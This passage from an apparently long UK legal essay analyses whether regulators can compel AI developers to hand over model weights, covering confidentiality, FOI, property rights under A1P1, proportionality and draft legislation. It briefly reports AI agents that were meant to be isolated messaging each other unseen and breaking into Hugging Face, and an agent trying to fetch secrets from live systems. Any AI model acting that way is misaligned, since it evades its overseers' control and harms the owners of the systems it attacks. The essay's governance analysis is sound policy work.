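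The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Toulson started from the principle that a body which obtains confidential information under a legal power generally owes a duty not to use it for other purposes. Parliament can override that duty, but vague words about functions were not enough. He relied on the principle of legality, saying that the more general the words, the harder it is likely to be to show that they override a basic right.

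That remark is strong authority on what officials may do with information they already hold. It doesn't support a developer's challenge to the notice itself, because nobody in the case disputed HMRC's right to hold the information. If the CMA obtained Model M to find out whether it steered shoppers, it could not pass the weights to AISI for research into cyberattacks merely because the government would find that useful. It could probably hire AISI's staff to help with its own shopping investigation, since it obtained the weights for that purpose.

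Several statutes back this up with criminal penalties. Section 19 of the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 makes it an offence for HMRC officials to disclose information about an identifiable taxpayer without authority. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 similarly restricts disclosure of what the CMA learns about businesses in competition investigations, and section 132 of the Data Protection Act 2018 restricts disclosure by the Information Commissioner's staff. All three protect "information", so if a company established that weights are not information, these bans might not cover a model that officials obtained another way, such as on a seized server.

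The bans also have exceptions. HMRC can disclose information under a court order, for a criminal investigation into a tax matter, or to another public body in certain cases where the public interest requires it. These exceptions are sensible for a set of accounts, but with a frontier model, each could let another organisation acquire a working copy, handled by its own staff under its own security.

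Theft of the copy is the larger worry, and the law of confidence offers little protection against it. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), hackers had taken customers' details from a retailer's systems. The High Court threw out a customer's claim for breach of confidence because the retailer had not itself disclosed or misused anything. If the same reasoning applied to a regulator whose server was hacked, the developer would need another basis for a claim. Ordinary notice powers don't provide one, unlike the rules on encryption keys.

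### Could a member of the public request Model M?

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request information that public bodies hold, and defines information as "information recorded in any form". If model weights are recorded information, which is the regulator's best argument for obtaining them, anyone could also request the regulator's copy. This is probably not a serious risk, because a public body can refuse outright where a statute forbids disclosure, as those covering HMRC, the CMA and the Commissioner generally do.

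AISI has no such statute, so it would rely on other exemptions. Chambers lists section 41, for information received in confidence, and section 43, for trade secrets and commercial interests. It also says that showing a secret to a regulator in confidence does not destroy its secrecy. Section 43 involves a public interest test, but it is hard to imagine that test favouring the publication of a frontier model.

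Copyright would not protect a developer against disclosure of its weights under the Freedom of Information Act. In Out-Law News' *Disclosure of copyright-protected information under FOI not a breach of copyright law*, the ICO explains that copyright doesn't prevent a public body from releasing a work under the Act, although the recipient must still respect it. That obligation would do little for a developer whose weights were already on a file-sharing site. According to ICO guidance, a tribunal considered a request under the environmental rules for Ofcom's database of mobile phone masts, which Ofcom had compiled from information supplied by the network operators. The tribunal held that a merely technical infringement of the operators' rights was not enough to justify refusal, but accepted that losing licensing income was real harm.

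Intellectual property is therefore a poor reason to refuse a valid notice but a good basis for negotiating its terms. Before sending Model M, a developer could ask the regulator to say what it will use the weights for and who will have access, to agree not to retrain the model, and to give warning before sharing the weights or answering a request for them. It could also ask for a deletion date and for compensation if the copy leaked. The regulator could agree to most of these terms without weakening its investigation, but unless the statute expressly required them, the developer would largely depend on the regulator's willingness to agree.

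## Does the human right to property protect weights?

Terms that depend on a regulator's goodwill offer little protection, so a developer would look for a right that the regulator must respect. The obvious candidate is Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights (A1P1), which entitles "every natural or legal person" to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions, so companies can rely on it. A1P1 would help most against the CMA, because the digital markets Act lets the CMA demand anything it considers relevant and contains no proportionality rule.

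### How the right binds a regulator

The European Court of Human Rights reads A1P1 as containing three rules. The first is a general guarantee of peaceful enjoyment of possessions. The second, on deprivation, lets a state take someone's possessions only in the public interest and on conditions provided by law. The third, on control of use, recognises that states may regulate what people do with their property and may enforce taxes and penalties. The Court of Appeal went through all three in *BAT CA Judgment* (2016), a challenge by British American Tobacco and other companies to the rules on plain cigarette packaging.

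The Human Rights Act 1998 gives the Convention effect in British courts. Hill Dickinson's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions designations in conjoined appeals* explains that it is unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right. An authority has a defence if an Act of Parliament left it no choice, but a regulator that "may" demand information always has a choice. The 1998 Act also requires courts to read other legislation compatibly with Convention rights as far as possible.

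So the developer of Model M could challenge the notice by arguing either that this particular demand breaches A1P1 or that the court must read words such as "any information" as excluding working models. A judge would normally prefer to decide on the first argument, because quashing one notice leaves the power intact for future investigations.

### Is a weights file a possession?

English judges have been reluctant to treat information as property. The usual example from criminal law is *Oxford v Moss*, the case about the student who read an examination paper. The leading civil case is *Your Response v Datateam Business Media* (2014), in which a firm that looked after a magazine publisher's subscriber database refused to release it until the publisher paid its fees. A garage can keep a car until its bill is paid, under a right called a lien. The Court of Appeal held that the firm could not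 do the same, because a lien depends on possession and nobody can possess an electronic database. According to Mondaq's *Intangible property, such as electronic databases, may not be subject to liens*, the judges accepted that there was a powerful case for changing the law but thought Parliament should do it.

The firm had pointed out that court rules require litigants to disclose electronic documents. The judges replied that it was a "far cry" from those rules to holding that people can possess electronic documents as they possess physical objects (quoted in Mondaq's *Intangible property*). A regulator can therefore consistently say that Model M's weights are a document the developer must produce and that the developer does not own them in the way it owns its servers.

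This doesn't defeat the A1P1 argument, because "possessions" in the Convention has its own meaning, independent of how national law classifies things. In *Anheuser-Busch v Portugal* (2007), the American brewer applied to register "Budweiser" as a trade mark in Portugal, and a Czech brewery with an older claim to the name opposed it. The Strasbourg court held that A1P1 protects intellectual property, including an application to register a trade mark. The American company still lost, because the Portuguese courts had settled a genuine dispute between two private companies and the state had not interfered with its possessions.

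An English case comes closer to weights. In *Veolia ES Nottinghamshire Ltd v Nottinghamshire County Council & Ors* (2010), a local resident had asked to see the council's contract with the waste company Veolia, using an audit law that let "persons interested" inspect a council's accounts, contracts and bills. Veolia objected, mainly because parts of the contract set out its financial model and profit margin. Lord Justice Rix saw no reason why valuable confidential commercial information could not be a "possession". All three judges agreed to read the audit law as though it contained an exception for confidential information that the Convention protects. Parliament had written an exception for personal information and none for commercial secrets, but the judges rejected the argument that this ruled out other exceptions (*expressio unius*).

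Nobody in the case could cite a Strasbourg decision that treated confidential information as a possession, and the council was willing to assume that it was one, so the judges heard little argument against the point. Still, the reasoning fits weights well, because they are secret and commercially valuable, and a rival could exploit them far more easily than Veolia's profit margin. Model M's weights are therefore very probably possessions under A1P1.

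*Veolia* is less helpful to the developer on what follows. Dowen was a member of the public who wanted the information for his own purposes, and the judges were worried about commercial secrets reaching competitors. Rix remarked that access by the council's auditor "would be plainly justified", and a regulator would say it is in the same position. But a regulator with Model M's weights has the product itself, whereas an auditor who knows Veolia's profit margin can't use it to provide the waste service, so the remark doesn't settle the point.

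Rix also doubted that the common law had always treated confidentiality as a fundamental right, and he refused to give it the absolute protection that legal privilege has. That makes the principle of legality harder for a developer to rely on, so A1P1, which involves a balancing exercise, is the better argument.

### What the 2025 Act changes

English law used to divide personal property into things people can physically possess, such as gold bars, and rights they can enforce only in court, such as debts. A crypto-token fits neither category. Since 2 December 2025, the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* has provided that a thing, including one that is "digital or electronic in nature", can be the object of personal property rights even if it fits neither category. The Act covers England and Wales and Northern Ireland, but not Scotland.

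The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 removes an objection to treating digital assets as property, but doesn't grant anyone a right. Clyde & Co's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't confirm that any particular type of asset is property. The government's factsheet, *Property (Digital Assets Etc.) Bill*, mentions digital files as one kind of digital asset, but leaves the courts to apply the common law tests to each kind.

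Weights probably fail one of those tests. Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026) lists the usual marks of property, including exclusive control and "rivalrousness", which means that one person's use of a thing interferes with another's. A developer that sends Model M to a regulator still has the file, unlike someone who transfers a crypto-token. The factsheet distinguishes tokens from other data because nobody can duplicate a token.

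The developer could answer that secrecy is rivalrous even if the file isn't, since each new holder makes the weights less exclusive. That is true, but the law of confidence already protects secrecy, so a judge would have little reason to create a new kind of property to protect it. The 2025 Act therefore helps the developer in one modest way, by preventing a regulator from arguing that weights can't be property merely because they are neither things in possession nor things in action.

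### Deprivation, control of use, or neither?

If weights are possessions, the next question is whether a notice deprives the owner of them or controls their use. A state normally has to pay compensation when it deprives someone of property, but compensation for controlling its use is rare.

The plain packaging rules stopped cigarette companies from putting their logos on packets. The companies said this deprived them of their trade marks. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because they still owned the marks and could make some meaningful use of them, for instance against counterfeiters and in trade magazines. A state can deprive an owner of property without taking legal title, as Greece did when its navy built a base and a holiday resort on a man's land. But loss of value alone is not enough. The Strasbourg court treated a ban on selling certain beef products as control of use rather than deprivation,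 even though the ban put the company that complained out of business.

Model M's developer would keep far more than the cigarette companies did. It could still sell, improve and license the model without restriction, so a notice is very unlikely to count as deprivation. Nor is a notice an obvious case of control, since the developer would still decide what to do with its model. A judge might still treat it as control, because the Court of Appeal gave weight to whether an interference forms part of a general scheme of regulation.

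The general rule on peaceful enjoyment may fit better. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v Sweden* (1982), Stockholm had permits to expropriate two properties and left them unused but in force for years, in one case for 23. The owners kept their buildings and could legally sell them, but the threat of expropriation made selling much harder. The Strasbourg court considered the permits under the general rule and found a breach because the owners had borne an excessive burden. A copy of Model M on a government server is likewise a continuing threat to an owner who has formally lost nothing.

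The packaging case also helps the developer on one point. The Court of Appeal stressed that intellectual property rights are rights to stop other people from doing things, and the cigarette companies kept those rights in full. A developer's interest in secret weights is also mainly an interest in keeping others out, and a notice limits its ability to do so, though only in favour of one authority. The interference is therefore more serious than the list of things the developer can still do would suggest.

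Even so, the developer probably couldn't insist on payment for a copy. The Court of Appeal accepted that a severe enough control of use can require compensation and cited *Mott*, in which the Environment Agency cut a salmon fisherman's permitted catch so far that little of his fishing right was left. A securely held copy would interfere far less with the developer's property.

If Model M's weights leaked onto a file-sharing site, by contrast, their secrecy would be permanently lost, and the developer could argue that the state had in substance destroyed the possession. The Strasbourg court has sometimes held states responsible for failing to protect property, as in *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), where the authorities knew that a rubbish tip might explode but did nothing, and the explosion destroyed a man's home. A developer could argue the same against a regulator that ignored known weaknesses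 in its own security, and the Human Rights Act lets courts award damages. This would be a new use of the case, but the law of confidence offers the developer little help when the thief is a stranger.

### The copied server in Bergen

No court appears to have applied the Convention to a demand for model weights. The closest Strasbourg case on bulk copying is *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013). The companies relied on Article 8 (private life, home and correspondence) rather than A1P1, but the reasoning on proportionality carries over fairly well to A1P1.

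In March 2004, tax officials auditing one of three companies that shared a server in Bergen demanded a copy of everything on it. The companies offered access and passwords but refused to provide a copy, because the server also held other companies' data and employees' private emails. As a compromise, they handed over a backup tape with 112,316 files, about 41 gigabytes, on the understanding that officials would seal it until the authorities ruled on their complaint. Only a small part of the tape's contents was relevant to the audit. The Norwegian Supreme Court upheld the demand by four votes to one.

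The Strasbourg court found no breach, by five votes to two. It called the interference far-reaching, since officials had obtained everything regardless of relevance, but it allowed the state more latitude because the targets were companies. The tax law dated from the era of paper archives, and the court thought the companies could have foreseen, with legal advice, that it would extend to a copy of a server. It also blamed them in part for mixing their archives. No judge had approved the demand in advance, so much depended on the safeguards:

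| Safeguard in Norway | Equivalent for Model M |
|---|---|
| Officials sealed the tape while the companies complained | Encrypted weights, with the key held back until a court rules |
| The companies could attend when officials opened and reviewed it | An engineer from the developer present, or a log of everyone who used the model |
| Officials had to return irrelevant documents | None, because nobody can separate the relevant weights |
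| Officials would delete the copy and all traces after the review | Destruction of the key and of any compressed or retrained versions |

A regulator would cite the case to show that an authority may take a complete copy under a law that does not expressly provide for one. The developer would reply that the Norwegian safeguards were in legislation, whereas most British notice powers leave safeguards to the regulator. The Strasbourg court also thought the measure less serious than a criminal search because refusal had only administrative consequences, but a British developer that refuses could face very large fines.

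The reasoning of the two dissenting judges would have helped a developer more. They thought a power to review an archive did not include a power to copy it, and that officials had taken a copy for convenience when an on-site inspection would have worked. They also complained that the law had no rules on keeping, returning or destroying the copy. That complaint has some force, because tax officials had reviewed the copy in early 2006, while the case was still in the courts, to help the police with a separate criminal investigation. The companies apparently did not object, and the court expressed no view.

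### The four questions

Under the Human Rights Act, British courts decide whether an interference is proportionate by asking the four questions in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. A majority of the Supreme Court held the ban unlawful, mainly because the Treasury had singled out one bank when others posed a similar risk. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) quotes Lord Reed's version of the questions, which in short are:

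1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Could the authority have used something less intrusive "without unacceptably compromising" the aim?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

The Supreme Court confirmed this test in 2025, when it upheld an asset freeze on the businessman Eugene Shvidler (UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* (2025)). The court decides for itself whether a measure is proportionate, but it may give some respect to the balance the authority struck (Mondaq's *The UK's hard line on sanctions*).

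The Model M notice gives no reason for wanting the weights, so a court could not answer the first question. Suppose that the Information Commissioner serves it after three hospitals report that Model M has repeated passages from patients' records, and the developer says its own tests found no such passages. Suppose also that the weights count as a document, since A1P1 requires a legal basis before proportionality arises.

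### A copy that the Commissioner keeps

The Commissioner wants the version that customers were using, and plans to keep it until the investigation ends, perhaps in a year.

Protecting patients' records is clearly important enough, so the first question causes no trouble.

A copy is also rationally connected to that aim if the Commissioner can use it. Officials could feed in each record and calculate how likely the model is to repeat it. Without suitable processors or staff, the Commissioner could only store the file, which would not advance the aim. A demand for every checkpoint would have a weaker connection, because the hospitals' complaints concern only the version that customers used. The majority in Shvidler's case was easier to satisfy than Lord Leggatt, who dissented because he thought the government had failed to show a rational connection, according to Dechert's *UK Supreme Court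 Sets a High Bar for Challenges to Sanctions Designations*.

The demand would probably fail on the third question. If the hospitals supplied 5,000 records of 200 tokens each, a computer processing a modest 1,000 tokens a second would get through all million tokens in about 17 minutes. Even with 50 different introductions to each record, the test would take only about 14 hours, so the Commissioner doesn't need a copy for a year. The developer could offer to host the test on its own machines, and the Commissioner would have to explain why that wasn't good enough.

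One possible explanation is that the Commissioner caught the developer altering test results or swapping checkpoints. Alternatively, the developer may have refused any other arrangement, or the hospitals may object to the test itself, because officials would be entering real patients' records on the computers of the company under investigation. A sealed environment might solve that last problem if the technology could handle a model of this size. Lord Reed's word "unacceptably" means that a regulator doesn't have to accept a less intrusive alternative that is much worse.

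If the demand passed the first three questions, the fourth would depend mostly on security. Suppose that keeping Model M exclusive is worth £5 billion to the developer and thieves have a one in 500 chance of stealing the Commissioner's copy during the year. The expected loss is £10 million. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, keeping the copy for only three weeks reduces the expected loss to about £600,000. No judge would do this sum with invented figures, but it shows why the retention period, encryption and a deletion date could decide the case. The *Bank Mellat* majority would also want to know why the Commissioner had demanded this developer's weights if it had accepted ordinary tests from others in the same position.

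### Supervised access on the developer's machines

Suppose the Commissioner asks for three weeks of access at the developer's office. The Commissioner's experts would choose the questions and see the token probabilities, with the developer's engineers in the room.

The aim is the same. The rational connection depends on whether the experts are testing the right model, so they would need to compare the file's digital fingerprint with one the developer recorded when it released that version. If the developer kept no such record, the connection would be weaker but probably still sufficient.

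On the third question, the developer might say that its own engineers could run the tests and send in the results. This argument would fail if the Commissioner had good reason to doubt the earlier tests, and reports from three hospitals are a fairly good reason. The third question would still limit the access the experts could get. They need token probabilities to find memorised records, but they don't need to retrain the model or read all its activations, so a demand for full white-box access would be hard to justify in this investigation.

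Supervised access imposes a light burden by comparison. Running eight processors day and night for three weeks takes about 4,000 processor-hours, which costs roughly £12,000 at £3 an hour, plus the engineers' time. Very little information beyond the results could leak. Article 8 might also apply, because the Strasbourg court treats business premises as a kind of "home", but the same facts would justify the visit. Supervised access would very probably satisfy all four questions.

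The weakness of supervised access is its legal basis. The Commissioner's assessment notices let officials observe the processing of personal data on a company's premises, but may not let them run their own tests. The Commissioner may therefore be unable to compel the more proportionate measure, so much depends on how the developer responds to the notice. If it offers supervised access in writing, a demand for a copy will probably fail the third question, which asks whether a less intrusive measure was available. If it refuses both, the Commissioner can say that none was, and a judge would have much less reason to protect the weights.

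## What would an express power have to say?

As the law stands, a regulator may have a better claim to a copy of Model M than to three weeks of supervised work on it. This is the wrong way round, and Parliament could correct it with an express power. Ministers, peers, campaigners and the European Union have all drafted provisions that come close to one. Nearly all of these provide for access to a model that stays with its developer, and one campaign group's bill mentions weights only to let a court order their destruction.

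### The government's clause on AI agents

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, health and water. Its AI provisions followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and 700 of them carried out the attack.

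On 19 October the government tabled a new clause in the Lords in the name of Baroness Lloyd of Effra. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause as intended to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with regulations and an industry consultation to follow.

Commentators disagree about how much the Bill does. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for refusal. It could also reach developers anywhere in the world. If a British energy company used an American model, for instance, the developer could come under the Bill as a "critical supplier".

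The clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for LBC, Miller says this is too weak. Miller's company, HelmGuard, caught one of its own agents trying to fetch secrets from its live systems, and its defences stopped the attempt. The clause would not have applied because there was no incident.

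Both accounts could be right, since the clause could combine wide powers with a narrow trigger. It would then be of little use to a regulator that wanted to examine Model M before release, when there has been no incident to investigate.

Neither account suggests that the clause names weights. "Inspect" and "test" are words for access. Regulations might define them more closely, but ministers could not safely use regulations to add a power to demand the weights. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the Treasury had frozen terrorism suspects' assets by orders under a 1946 Act, which let ministers do whatever was "necessary or expedient" to carry out certain United Nations decisions. The Supreme Court quashed the main order because such general words did not authorise so severe an interference with people's rights, and Parliament had to pass an emergency Act within weeks. A developer could challenge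 regulations that demanded its weights on the same ground, unless the Act clearly allowed them.

A court that expects Parliament to confront what it is doing would find little evidence of that in the Commons debate on 24 November. Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her, according to Miller. The Bill had apparently not become law at the start of December. The Prime Minister was still promising to pass it on 30 November, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming" the next day.

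### What peers and campaigners drafted

Individual peers had already proposed stronger AI powers over the summer, in amendments listed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Lord Clement-Jones's clause would let AISI set safety standards for certain frontier systems, "inspect" the systems and their developers' practices, and order a developer to suspend a system that fell short. The clause would apply only where a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential activities. It leaves notice, appeal and enforcement to regulations. It doesn't explain what inspecting a model involves, and the word may not include running one, just as permission to inspect a car doesn't obviously include driving it. AISI would also struggle to argue that it could copy a model, since other Acts treat inspecting and copying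 as separate powers.

Baroness Kidron's clause would instead require a developer to show that its product could not cross certain "red lines", such as resisting shutdown or helping terrorists to attack critical infrastructure. AISI would have to approve the product before anyone could offer it in Britain. The clause contains no power to demand anything, but AISI might not need one, because a developer that refused access would not get approval. Questioning a model can show that it does something dangerous but can hardly ever show that it is incapable of it, so AISI could reasonably insist on white-box access before approving any product.

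The clause covers only "relevant digital services", and Kidron tabled a separate amendment to find out whether that phrase includes generative AI. AISI still had no statutory powers in December, so neither peer's proposal had taken effect.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a complete draft by a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Developing superintelligence would carry a sentence of up to life imprisonment. Inspectors could visit companies that have monitoring duties under the bill, or that ministers reasonably suspect of an offence. Section 25 would let them require access to "any AI system", operate and test it, and demand technical help. They could also forbid the developer to keep the detailed results, or to watch or record the tests except where strictly necessary to give that help. No other draft addresses so directly the risk that a company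 learns what a regulator is looking for.

The bill names "model weights, parameters, and trained or partially trained models" in section 17, which concerns punishment. After a conviction, the court must order the forfeiture of these items and of every copy, derivative and backup, and then have them destroyed unless investigators need to keep some as evidence.

Section 25 also lets inspectors copy "any document, record or data" they find, and a weights file is surely data. A developer would reply that the bill mentions weights explicitly where it means to cover them, and that section 25 offers access instead of copies. So the dispute over Model M could arise even under a bill written with advanced AI in mind. The bill also makes it an offence to operate a superintelligent system, binds the Crown to that rule and contains no express exemption for inspectors. A court would probably infer an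 exemption from section 25, but an inspector might want an express one before starting the test.

### The EU's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which does not apply in the UK, lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the provider complies with the Act when documents are not enough to establish this. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

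The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other programs send questions to a model. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the possible fines, which reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements to implementing rules.

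Article 92 of the EU AI Act names source code but not weights, although Article 53 exempts some open models whose "parameters, including the weights" are public. A provider could argue that the omission was deliberate. The Commission could answer that "further appropriate technical means" is wide enough to cover white-box testing, and it probably is. It is harder to read the phrase as covering a copy of the weights, because the Article provides for access to a model through tools, and someone who has the file doesn't need them. The implementing rules can't widen the Article, so they are unlikely to solve this problem.

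Annex VII of the Act comes closer to naming weights in a power of access. It covers independent certification of certain high-risk systems, and lets the certifying body access "trained models", including their "relevant parameters". The power only allows access, and the certifier must make a reasoned request after all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

Measured against what a power to obtain a frontier model would need, these drafts have different gaps:

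| What the power needs | EU AI Act | ControlAI's bill | Lord Clement-Jones's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the model's files | parameters mentioned, mainly in Annex VII | yes, but only for forfeiture | no |
| Least intrusive method first | documents before evaluation in compliance cases; trained models last in Annex VII | no | only a general regard for proportionality |
| Permission to run the model | implied by "evaluations" | yes | unclear |
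| Deletion | when the authority no longer needs the data | only after a conviction | no |
| Limits on passing it on | general duty of confidentiality | use limited to the bill's purposes | no |
| Compensation for a leak | none specified | no | no |

### An illustrative clause

The author wrote the following clause to show what a complete power might contain. It is not before Parliament, and a professional drafter would make it longer.

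An express power would have to let the authority require the developer of a frontier model, by notice, to do one or more of the following: run specified tests and provide the results; let authorised persons put their own questions and tasks to the model with specified safeguards switched off; let them examine and alter the weights and internal values of a copy kept on the developer's equipment; or deliver a copy to a secure facility. "Model" would mean the checkpoint identified in the notice, including its trained weights, its configuration and tokenizer files, and the software needed to run it. Each requirement would have to be necessary and proportionate for investigating a serious risk to the public, and the authority could impose it only if no earlier requirement in the list would be sufficient or the developer had refused to comply with one that would. Delivery would also need a High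 Court judge's approval. The authority could copy, run and modify the model for the purpose stated in the notice without infringing copyright or database right or breaching any duty of confidence. It would have to encrypt any copy not in use, record every use, and destroy the copy and every altered or compressed version within 60 days, unless a judge allowed longer. Nobody could use a copy for another purpose or disclose it outside the facility without a judge's permission, and the Freedom of Information Act 2000 would not apply to it. The authority would have to compensate the developer, up to a limit set by regulations, for loss caused by the theft or disclosure of a copy in its keeping, even if nobody was at fault. The power would also have to state that it does not affect the meaning of "information" or "document" in any other Act.

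Subsection (2) makes it unnecessary to decide whether weights are information, a document or a program. It covers one checkpoint, which the notice could identify by a digital fingerprint, so officials can't ask for every version the developer has saved. It includes the inference code but excludes records needed only to resume training.

The clause doesn't define "frontier model", and any definition will become outdated. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A fixed threshold like this becomes less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less computing. Lord Clement-Jones's amendment would let ministers set the criteria by regulations, using computing, capabilities or other factors. This seems more sensible because ministers can update regulations without a new Act.

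The order of the list in subsection (1) is the most important part of the clause. Parliament took the same approach in 2000, when it let authorities insist on an encryption key only if the decrypted message would not be enough. Ofcom and the CMA can already order tests like those in paragraph (a) within their own fields, but (b) and (c) would be new for most regulators. If the Commissioner wanted to know whether Model M had memorised patients' records, paragraph (c) would be enough, so a judge would refuse a copy. Paragraph (d) would be for cases such as when a developer had swapped checkpoints during earlier tests.

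Without the words about refusal in subsection (3), a developer could block the use of paragraph (c) and then argue that the authority could not move on to (d), because (c) would have been sufficient if the developer had allowed it.

Some developers might prefer (d) to (c). If technically feasible, putting a copy in a sealed environment run by a neutral host might reveal less about a model's design than weeks of white-box work by outside experts. The term "secure facility" is broad enough to allow this arrangement, and the judge could require it. The clause could also adopt ControlAI's rule against recording the tests, at least where the developer is under investigation.

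Subsection (4) removes the doubt about whether a general notice power "specifically" authorises copying. This matters most when officials retrain a model to see what its refusals conceal. The subsection's protection covers only intellectual property and confidence. If officials ran Model M with an internet connection and it broke into somebody's systems, as agents OpenAI was testing did at Hugging Face, the subsection would give the officials no defence.

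The EU Act requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it. That rule is reasonable for documents, but an authority can always find something else to ask a model, so it could honestly say for years that it still needed the weights. Subsection (5) therefore sets a limit of sixty days. The number is arbitrary, but it allows for the three weeks of testing in the earlier example and a good deal of delay. The authority has to delete only versions of the model, so it can keep its test results. If a prosecution followed and the defence wanted to repeat the tests, a judge could extend the period.

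Onward disclosure needs stricter rules for weights than for ordinary security information. Telecompaper reports that the government plans to limit international sharing under the cyber Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). This would still allow sharing with 35 foreign countries, which may be sensible for warnings about an attack, but no developer would regard it as a meaningful restriction on who could receive its model.

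Compensation is probably the part of the power that the Treasury would resist. There are partial precedents. People can sue over the mishandling of encryption keys, and another amendment on UK Parliament's list, which would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency, would allow the High Court to order compensation. Parliament has also made nuclear site operators liable without proof of fault, up to a limit. The argument for making the authority liable in the same way is that a developer can't supervise its security and would struggle to prove what went wrong. The limit would stop a single theft from costing the state billions, but it would also leave the developer with much of the loss.

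A developer would have to prove that the leaked file came from the authority and not from the developer's own servers. It could mark the authority's copy by changing the last binary digit of 10,000 secretly chosen weights. In the two-byte format described earlier, each marked weight would change by less than 1%, and in a trillion-weight model only one weight in 100 million would change, so the model's answers should be almost the same. If a leaked file contained the marks, it almost certainly came from the authority. But the marked copy would no longer match the fingerprint of the released version, so officials would need to compare the two files on the developer's machines before delivery. A thief who suspected the marks could obscure them by adding small random changes to every weight.

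Subsection (8) addresses the argument that naming something in one Act implies that other Acts exclude it. Under it, neither the CMA nor a developer facing a CMA notice could cite the new clause as proof that the older power covers or excludes weights.

### The case against naming weights

Parliament could enact the clause without paragraph (d), and there are good reasons to do so. ControlAI wants to imprison people for building superintelligence, yet its testing power provides for access, with no express right to a copy. The EU's power does the same, and its drafters were also willing to enforce strictly. A British minister would therefore need to explain why a UK regulator needs a copy. The best explanation is that a developer might cheat during testing, but Parliament could deal with that through heavy penalties, unannounced visits and a duty to record the fingerprint of every released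 checkpoint.

A copy also creates another place to steal the model from, and Britain would not be the only country to want one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each government's copy has a one in 500 chance of theft in a year. If ten governments hold copies, the chance that thieves get at least one is:

1 − 0.998^10 ≈ 2%

That is about one in 50 every year, and the tenth government's security may be much worse than the first's. Once Britain had demanded weights itself, it would find it hard to object to other countries doing the same, including to British companies.

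It is harder to assess the Business Secretary's argument that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it legislates. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Some MPs, including Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, want dedicated AI safety laws anyway, according to Nation.Cymru.

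These figures show that developers treat countries differently, but they are weak evidence of how a power to test models would affect releases. Britain had no general power of that kind, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU's figure reflects all of its rules, including those on data protection and competition. Even if a new testing law raised Britain's rate to the EU's, about four more releases in every hundred would be delayed or withheld. But one of those four might be the model that British security teams most needed, which is Smith's main worry.

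A demand for weights would probably deter developers more than a demand for access. Three weeks of supervised testing takes up some of a developer's computing and its engineers' time, and the large companies already accept something similar from evaluators they choose. Handing over the weights puts the whole product at risk, and the US government might also tell an American company to refuse. If a company has no files, staff or sales in Britain, no wording of the power will obtain its weights.

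Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, suggests to ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Such a condition would work better for access than for handover, because a developer that wanted British customers could meet it without giving away its product. Parliament could make paragraphs (a) to (c) conditions of selling in Britain and leave out (d), along with most of the safeguards needed only for a copy. Regulators would then have to accept relying on machines the developer controls in a few cases, such as when a developer is skilled at hiding what it has changed.
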